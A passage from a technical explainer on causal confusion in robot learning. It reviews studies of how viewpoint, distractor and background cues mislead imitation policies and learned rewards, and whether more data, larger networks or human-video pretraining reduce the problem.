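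Mistaken answers also do more harm when the two options are close in quality. Wu reversed 30% of the labels used to train a reward model. The model changed its preference on 23% of pairs when the reversed labels came from the pairs with the clearest difference in quality, and on 40% when they came from the closest pairs. A method that picks the questions that are hardest for the model may therefore collect many answers that people are unsure of too. The best questions are hard for the model but easy for the person. For example, if the clips have always shown good tea and a tap together, a useful question is "Would you rather have good tea without a tap, or a tap without tea?"

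### Tests that nobody should run

Acting gives the most direct evidence, but it means trying policies that are probably wrong. Tens of episodes are harmless in a simulated Hopper, but on a road the car would have to try policies such as the one that brakes only when its brake indicator is already lit. De Haan and colleagues note that questioning the expert has a similar problem if the expert has to experience the situation, because nobody can put a human driver in danger to see how they react.

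An engineer can instead show the driver a picture with an empty road and the indicator on, and ask whether they would brake. A picture is good enough for this question, but a calm answer about a child running into the road may differ from what the driver would do at speed. ReQueST avoids real danger by asking about imagined situations, but it needs data to learn how the world behaves. Reddy and colleagues collected that data with random actions, which can cause accidents, and suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead. In the kitchen, the engineers could settle the questions about the spoon and the handle with cold water and an empty cup, and use the boiling kettle only after the robot stops lifting the cup every time the rim is touched.

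## Do more data and larger models reduce the problem?

Many engineers would rather collect more recordings or train a larger network than spend time questioning people and running experiments. More data and larger networks usually make a learner better at predicting what demonstrators do, but they reduce causal confusion only if the new recordings include cases where following the cue and pursuing the goal lead to different actions, or if the larger network makes better use of such cases already in the data.

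### How merging datasets ties a viewpoint to a task

Open X-Embodiment, a widely used open collection of robot demonstrations, has over a million recordings. Different laboratories collected its component datasets, each with its own robots, rooms, cameras and short list of tasks. Xing and colleagues found that images and instructions vary far less within each component than in the datasets used to train image-and-text models. The components also hardly overlap visually, so the look of a scene tends to show which component it came from.

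A policy can exploit this. Xing and colleagues tested three policies trained on the collection in a simulator. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one component of the collection, all three consistently picked up a Coke can from another component instead.

Xing and colleagues work out how closely viewpoint and task go together in the simplest merger, which combines two equally large datasets that have no viewpoints and no tasks in common. Within each dataset, any task can occur with any viewpoint. If $u$ is the task and $v$ the viewpoint, their measure is

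$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that one variable carries about the other, and $H$ is entropy, the number of bits it takes to specify a variable. The measure is 0 when viewpoint and task are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other.

The viewpoint reveals which of the two datasets a clip belongs to and nothing more, so $I$ is exactly 1 bit. Specifying the task takes 1 bit for the dataset plus the average entropy of the tasks within a dataset, and the same holds for the viewpoint. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the datasets, then

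$$\bar I=\frac{2}{2+C/2}=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, every entropy is 2 bits, $C$ is 8 and the measure is 4/12, or 0.33. The number of recordings doesn't appear in the formula, so ten times as many clips from the same two laboratories would leave the measure at 0.33.

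Variety within the datasets doesn't remove the shared bit either. In the second case, the viewpoint still narrows eight tasks down to four. The shared bit is a smaller part of the information the policy needs, so the policy is probably less likely to use it as a shortcut, but only overlap between the datasets can remove it.

Results from simulated experiments were mostly consistent with this analysis. Xing and colleagues trained policies on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own range of viewpoints and its own object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. Widening the range of viewpoints within each set, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the reliance on viewpoint in all three kinds of policy they tried, including π0, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. The policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the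 right task, so a policy with a success rate of zero can still have become less reliant on viewpoint. Adding object positions didn't help a policy that received no instructions.

### A third object, and ten viewpoints

On a real robot, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, to the two sets that had taught π0 to follow the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction. The two original objects still appeared from only one viewpoint each. The shortcut score below is a human rating of how strongly the policy tended towards the task that the viewpoint indicated.

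| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with viewpoints swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial views of each scene from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The viewpoint still gave some information about the task after the third object was added. If half the clips from each camera show the new object, that information amounts to half a bit, and the measure falls from 1 to 0.4. But each camera now shows two tasks, so a policy that ignores the instruction gets many of its training clips wrong. Apparently that was enough to make the policy follow the instruction, even though no training clip showed an original object from the other camera.

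In the third row, an image model redrew every frame from the other camera's position, which requires no new demonstrations. Swapping objects between pictures worked less completely. It cut the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 in another real-robot test and from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

More variety can also make things worse. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own viewpoint. MiniVLA, a vision-language-action model with fewer than a billion parameters, then failed every test in which these pairings were swapped. The change had strengthened the link between viewpoint and task. When five tasks shared each of the two viewpoints, the viewpoint carried 1 bit of information about the task and the measure was 0.46. With ten viewpoints, it carried all 3.3 bits needed to identify the task, and the measure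 rose to 1.

### Eight times as many demonstrations

Adding the third object also made the training set bigger, so size alone might account for some of the gain. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of size directly. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object into a named container on a real robot, with six objects and three containers on the table. They used training sets of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations and trained every policy for the same number of steps.

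Separate trials tested for two errors. In some, a distracting object near the robot's wrist camera could draw the gripper away from the named object. In others, the gripper closed on nothing, and the robot might lift it anyway. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on altered data.

| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary | Chose distractor, ordinary | Lifted nothing, ordinary | Success, altered | Chose distractor, altered | Lifted nothing, altered |
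|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 30% | 74% | 86% | 48% | 38% | 46% |
| 250 | 36% | 70% | 84% | 66% | 28% | 34% |
| 500 | 42% | 68% | 82% | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 66% | 80% | 96% | 14% | 18% |

With ordinary data, eight times as many demonstrations raised success by 18 points but hardly changed either error rate. The error rates come from 50 trials per policy and are uncertain by 11 to 13 points either way at 500 demonstrations, so the fall in empty lifts from 86% to 80% could be due to chance.

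The two errors have different causes. The empty-gripper error occurs because the gripper always lifts after closing in successful demonstrations, so an image of the empty gripper can't improve the prediction, however many demonstrations there are. This resembles the inertia problem in driving. The distractor error occurs because the named object fills the wrist camera's view as the operator reaches for it, so "go for the big object in view" predicts the movement about as well as the instruction does.

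Liu and colleagues therefore altered the data in three ways:

- An image-editing model added a plausible extra object to some of the wrist camera's pictures, away from the path of the grasp. The recorded action was still right, so these examples needed no new demonstrations.
- A vision-language model wrote more detailed instructions, with the object's position and distinguishing features.
- People recorded 200 clips of random arm movement and 200 clips of deliberate failures, such as near misses and empty grasps. The researchers cut these into short segments and labelled each with what it actually showed, for instance moving an empty gripper to the left and opening it.

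Each change mostly reduced the error it was aimed at. With 500 demonstrations, adding objects alone cut the choice of distractors from 68% to 36%, but empty lifts fell only from 82% to 80%. Adding failures and random movements alone cut empty lifts to 44%, but the choice of distractors fell only to 64%. Adding successful demonstrations of the same total duration left empty lifts at 80%, so the drop to 44% came from the kind of recording rather than the amount.

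The placement of the extra objects also mattered. When they could appear anywhere in the picture, including in the gripper's way, success fell slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning. The recorded movement was no longer correct for the edited scene, but the policy still learned from it.

With altered data, 125 demonstrations gave the same success rate as 1,000 ordinary ones. This comparison overstates how much less data was needed, because it doesn't count the recordings of failures and random movement that were also used in the altered training. The researchers also knew which errors they wanted to prevent, and they tested for those errors. The distractors in the tests were physical objects, though, so a policy couldn't pass by recognising signs of image editing. More demonstrations did help once the data had been altered. The success rate doubled between 125 and 1,000 demonstrations,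 and both errors continued to fall.

### A score that requires two kinds of response

Success rates can't show whether extra data has reduced the reliance on a cue, so Liu and colleagues devised a score based on pairs of inputs. They take an observation $o$ and edit it to get $e(o)$. Some edits should leave the action unchanged, such as adding an object off to the side or paraphrasing the instruction. Others should change the action by a known amount $\Delta a^*$, such as naming a different object. If $\pi$ is the policy and $a^*$ the correct action before the edit, they calculate

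$$R=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|\pi(e(o))-\pi(o)\|}{\|a^*\|}\right],\qquad
S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\langle\pi(e(o))-\pi(o),\,\Delta a^*\rangle}{\|\Delta a^*\|^2}\right].$$

The average for $R$ is over the edits that shouldn't matter, and the average for $S$ is over those that should. $R$ measures unwanted movement. $S$ is the share of the required change that the policy makes. Both are limited to the range from 0 to 1, and the score, GroundFscore, combines them as

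$$\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}.$$

Suppose naming a different cup should move the gripper's target 20 cm to the left, but the policy moves it only 10 cm. Then $S$ is 0.5. If an irrelevant object changes the planned movement by a tenth of the movement's size, $R$ is 0.1, and the score is 0.9/1.4, or 0.64. A policy that ignores its inputs has a perfect $R$ of 0, but its $S$ is also 0, so it scores 0.

Liu and colleagues' results without the wrist camera show why both parts are needed. The robot chose the distractor in only 12% of trials, fewer than with any other method, so a test that only added distractors would have ranked this policy first. But its success rate fell from 42% to 26%, and in a separate set of trials it selected the named object only 48% of the time, down from 88%.

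As ordinary demonstrations increased from 125 to 1,000, the average score rose only from 0.21 to 0.25. With altered data it rose from 0.36 to 0.66. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well policies avoided errors in the targeted trials, compared with 0.31 for ordinary success. Those policies came from the same study and mostly differed in the alterations described above, so the score may predict less well elsewhere. Using the score saves robot time, but to find $\Delta a^*$, an expert has to record what they would do from the same starting point in both versions of the scene, so somebody must already have thought of the discordant case.

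The ordinary policies also responded more to nouns than to verbs. In a simulator, Liu and colleagues restored the starting scene of one task and gave the instruction for another task with the same object, such as moving a stapler instead of pressing it. After ordinary fine-tuning, the robot performed the scene's original task 52% of the time and followed the instruction 36% of the time. With the altered data, it performed the original task 19% of the time and followed the instruction 71% of the time. The demonstrations already included both verbs, but ordinary fine-tuning had made little use of that evidence.

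### More comparisons for a reward

Tien and colleagues repeated their reward-learning experiments with three amounts of data. The table gives the success rates of the resulting policies.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |
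| HalfCheetah | 39.7% | 64.7% | 33.0% | 86.0% |

Feeding improved a lot, though the robot still failed four times in ten. Itch Scratching hardly changed. Reacher's success rate rose slightly, but its average true reward fell from −13.3 with the smallest set to −42.7 with the largest, because the robot spent so much effort spinning its arm. The accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons rose in all three tasks, including from 93.9% to 96.6% in Reacher.

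HalfCheetah, which has a simple reward for forward speed, is the best example of more data correcting a learned reward. The learned reward scored the poor policy above the good one (1,608 to 1,101) when trained on 780 comparisons, but scored the good policy far higher (816 to 191) when trained on 52,326. Training a policy on the corrected reward still failed because reinforcement learning didn't find the behaviour that the reward favoured, which more careful training would probably have fixed.

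The largest set was less informative than its number of comparisons suggests. Every attempt was paired with every other, so 40 attempts gave 780 comparisons and 324 attempts gave 52,326. That is 67 times the comparisons from about eight times the attempts. In Feeding, hardly any attempts carried the spoon past the mouth, and comparing the same attempts in more combinations doesn't add more examples of this.

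Extra data appeared to do harm when the judge sometimes chose the worse of two similar attempts. The policies got worse as the dataset grew, although the share of wrong labels hardly changed.

### A bigger network for the same reward

Tien and colleagues also tried a larger reward network. The usual network had two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 units, and the larger one had three hidden layers of 256 units and more than ten times as many weights. They used EPIC to measure each learned reward's distance from the true reward.

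| Situations used for the measurement | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to train the reward | 0.233 | 0.210 |
| Those reached while optimising it | 0.598 | 0.707 |

The larger network's predictions were more accurate where it had training data but less accurate in the situations the policy reached. A more flexible network can fit its training clips in more detail, but those clips do little to constrain its predictions elsewhere. Noisy labels had produced the same reversal.

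Performance improved steadily with network size in one case, Feeding with a reward learned from all 52,326 comparisons. On Reacher with the largest dataset, performance improved at first as the networks grew, then fell below that of the smallest network. With only 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to produce worse policies and to be less accurate on new comparisons, which suggests ordinary overfitting.

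All of these networks are tiny by current standards, and none was pretrained on data about arms, spoons or people. The results show that extra capacity alone doesn't fix a learned reward, but they give little indication of what a large pretrained model would learn from the same comparisons.

### Larger backbones and better benchmark scores

A vision-language-action model contains a pretrained image-and-text model, called its backbone. The backbone may encode a great deal about what objects are for and what instructions mean, so a better backbone might make the full model less likely to be misled by the camera angle. To check this, Gerigk and colleagues ran their swapped-viewpoint test on seven models, with small, medium and large differences between the viewpoints.

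Model size didn't predict the result. With the largest difference, π0 and π0.5 nearly always followed the viewpoint, while the much smaller SmolVLA never did. But MiniVLA, another small model added in a later test, followed the viewpoint every time.

The most useful comparison changed only SmolVLA's backbone. With an older version of the same backbone, the policy followed the viewpoint in 45% of trials at the largest difference. The variant most prone to the shortcut used PaliGemma, which is also π0's backbone. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores of the backbones tested, but the variant that used it had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate. These benchmarks mostly test what a model can work out from a picture and a text, and a policy can have that ability without using it to choose an action.

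Even when SmolVLA didn't follow the cue, it rarely completed the task if the viewpoints were far apart and swapped. Whether it followed a cue also depended on which cue it was. On a real robot, it never followed the colour of a cup alone, but it sometimes followed the colour and the blue towel together.

To find out where the models diverged, Gerigk and colleagues looked at $h$, the numbers in the last layer of the network that feed into the action. They recorded its average value for each task with its usual viewpoint, then presented a discordant case and calculated

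$$m=\frac{\|h-c_{\text{task}}\|-\|h-c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\|}.$$

Here $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average for the instructed task and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for the task that the viewpoint indicates. If $h$ is 3 units from $c_{\text{task}}$ and 1 unit from $c_{\text{cue}}$, and the two averages are 4 units apart, then $m$ is 0.5. A positive $m$ means the network's internal state is closer to the average for the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, $m$ correlated closely with how often the policy followed the viewpoint (rank correlation 0.83). Engineers can calculate $m$ from first frames alone, without running the robot.

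They then blocked the action part from accessing the image or the instruction, one layer at a time. In the early layers, the image pushed the internal state towards the wrong task in all three models tested this way. In SmolVLA, the instruction pushed it back in later layers, but in the models that relied more on the shortcut, this correction was weak or reversed. Task scrubbing strengthens the instruction's influence.

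Earlier training on robot actions helped somewhat. It made both SmolVLA and π0 respond more strongly to the instruction at the start of fine-tuning. In the simulator where the background colour was the cue, SmolVLA never followed the colour, but a version without this earlier training followed it in every trial. However, π0.5, which also had plenty of robot experience, followed the colour every time. Pretrained knowledge could have helped the models choose between viewpoint and instruction, but it evidently doesn't always affect their actions.

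Larger or more general models can still be better at other jobs, such as judging progress in video.

### Fifty thousand hours of human video

The best evidence that scale helps comes from policies pretrained on video from wearable cameras. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained policies on different amounts of this video, from 100 to 50,000 hours. The videos include estimates of hand movement, and the policies learned to predict both this movement and the next frames. They then trained every policy on the same robot demonstrations, 50 for each of 50 simulated tasks, all with a plain background and fixed lighting.

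| Test scenes | No human video | 100 hours | 5,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds and table textures | 29.2% | 49.1% | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights | 7.7% | 21.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |

In scenes like those in the demonstrations, success stayed between 87% and 89% however much video the policy had seen. In the changed scenes, it rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in hours of video. A version of the model that couldn't use predicted future frames when choosing actions showed the same pattern up to 10,000 hours. The figures are probably a little high, because Ma and colleagues tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best one separately for each kind of scene, but this would not produce the 24-point rise in the changed scenes.

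The gains also appeared on real robots. With a different tablecloth and lighting, average success on four tasks was 2.5% without human video and 67.5% with 50,000 hours of it.

These results bear on causal confusion because a policy that relied on the plain background would fail when the background changed, and pretraining on varied scenes made such failures less common. But the background in the robot demonstrations was the same for all 50 tasks, so it never indicated which task to do. Changing it removed something familiar but didn't suggest a different action. Clutter is a harder test because the robot may reach for an extra object, but the overall success rate doesn't distinguish that error from a dropped block or a missed handle.

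A later version of the model came closer to testing discordant cases. It received a picture of the desired result, and the same policy behaved differently when given different pictures, so the goal affected what it did. Showing that the goal would override a cue would require training data that pairs each goal with, say, one camera position, and a test that swaps the pairings. This test would be easy to run on policies pretrained on 100 and 50,000 hours, and it would be more informative about causal confusion than another tenfold increase in video.

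*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of robot data fixed and varied the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. On unseen recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting how the wrist would move through space fell by 20.2% for a vision-language-action model and 18.8% for a model that also predicts video. Errors in predicting wrist rotation and finger positions didn't fall consistently. Human and robot hands touch objects differently, and small errors in the estimated hand positions matter more for fine movements.

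After further training, success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the first model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the second. With 240 trials per policy, either rise could be due to chance, though both models improved. Doubling the first model's backbone from 4 to 8 billion parameters did not change how much it gained from human video. The video-predicting model gained less with a smaller backbone, so the benefit of size depended on what the network had to predict. None of these tests put a cue in conflict with the goal, and the main measure was error on held-out recordings, which causal confusion does not increase.

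*EgoScale* (2026) reports that the error in predicting human actions fell steadily with the logarithm of the hours of training data, up to more than 20,000 hours, and that this error strongly predicted how well real robots performed. The policies differed in how much data they had seen, and a policy that has seen more is usually better at most things. Prediction error can therefore rank such policies correctly even if they all share the same false cue. This is compatible with the driving experiments, in which the policy with the lower prediction error crashed more often, because those experiments compared policies with different inputs, one of which was misleading.

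Wang et al. caution in their survey that when a study mixes human and robot data, its gains can't automatically be credited to the human video. Ma et al. and Yuan et al. avoid this problem in their main comparisons by keeping the robot data the same. It is less clear which property of the video helps.

### Hours or variety?

Ma and colleagues built two series of training sets from the same 5,000 hours of video to separate the effect of duration from that of variety. Smaller sets in the first series covered fewer tasks and scenes, while those in the second still covered all of them, with less footage of each. At 100 hours, the first series had 62 tasks in 222 scenes and the second had 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes.

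Success rose faster with hours in the first series, and Ma and colleagues conclude that variety and duration should grow together. But both series end at the same 5,000-hour set, so the first must have started lower. This also means that, at the same small number of hours, short clips of many tasks taught the policy more than long footage of a few. This agrees with Yuan and colleagues, who found that video from one source led to 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist-movement error of a similar amount from several sources, though they acknowledge that the comparison also changed the robot supervision.

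This kind of variety can separate a cue from a goal without anyone planning it, because people in 3,000 places don't all keep their cups in the same position or tap their spoons. It doesn't help with habits that nearly everyone shares. Most people are right-handed, for example, so video from another thousand homes would still mostly show people reaching with the right hand. A robot with a better left arm would have to learn to use that arm from another source.

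### Counting discordant clips

Whether more recordings help depends partly on how the learner uses them. Suppose again that four of the tea company's 200 clips, or 2%, are discordant. If the company collects 10,000 clips with the same mix, 200 will be discordant. This gives a learner that compares explanations by Bayes' rule far more evidence for choosing between them.

A network that minimises its average error responds instead to the share of discordant clips, which is still 2%. Suppose it can rely either on the spoon touching the rim, which is wrong only in the discordant clips, or on the colour of the tea, which is hard to see and so misjudged in 5% of clips. Relying on the spoon gives the lower error whether there are 200 clips or 10,000. But scale can help indirectly. If more data or a better backbone lets the network judge the colour correctly in 99% of clips, the error from using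 the colour falls to 1%, and training starts to favour it. Something similar may explain why more demonstrations helped so much once Liu and colleagues had altered their data, since the policies could then lower their error by learning to perceive the scene more accurately.

If all 9,800 new clips show ordinary tea-making, the discordant share drops from 2% to 0.04%. The network would then have to judge the colour correctly in more than 99.96% of clips before relying on colour gave a lower training error than relying on the spoon. The added data makes reliance on the spoon harder to correct, even though all the discordant clips are still in the dataset. Something similar may have happened to the driving policies that had more trouble restarting after 100 hours of training data than after 10. A real network can combine both signals, so the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken literally.

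More data or a larger model therefore helps only if it raises the share of discordant clips or makes the real evidence easier to detect. Footage from new buildings, recorded failures and objects filmed from every camera can raise that share, and broad pretraining can sometimes make the evidence easier to detect. More footage from the same kitchen does neither if the network can already detect the tea easily.
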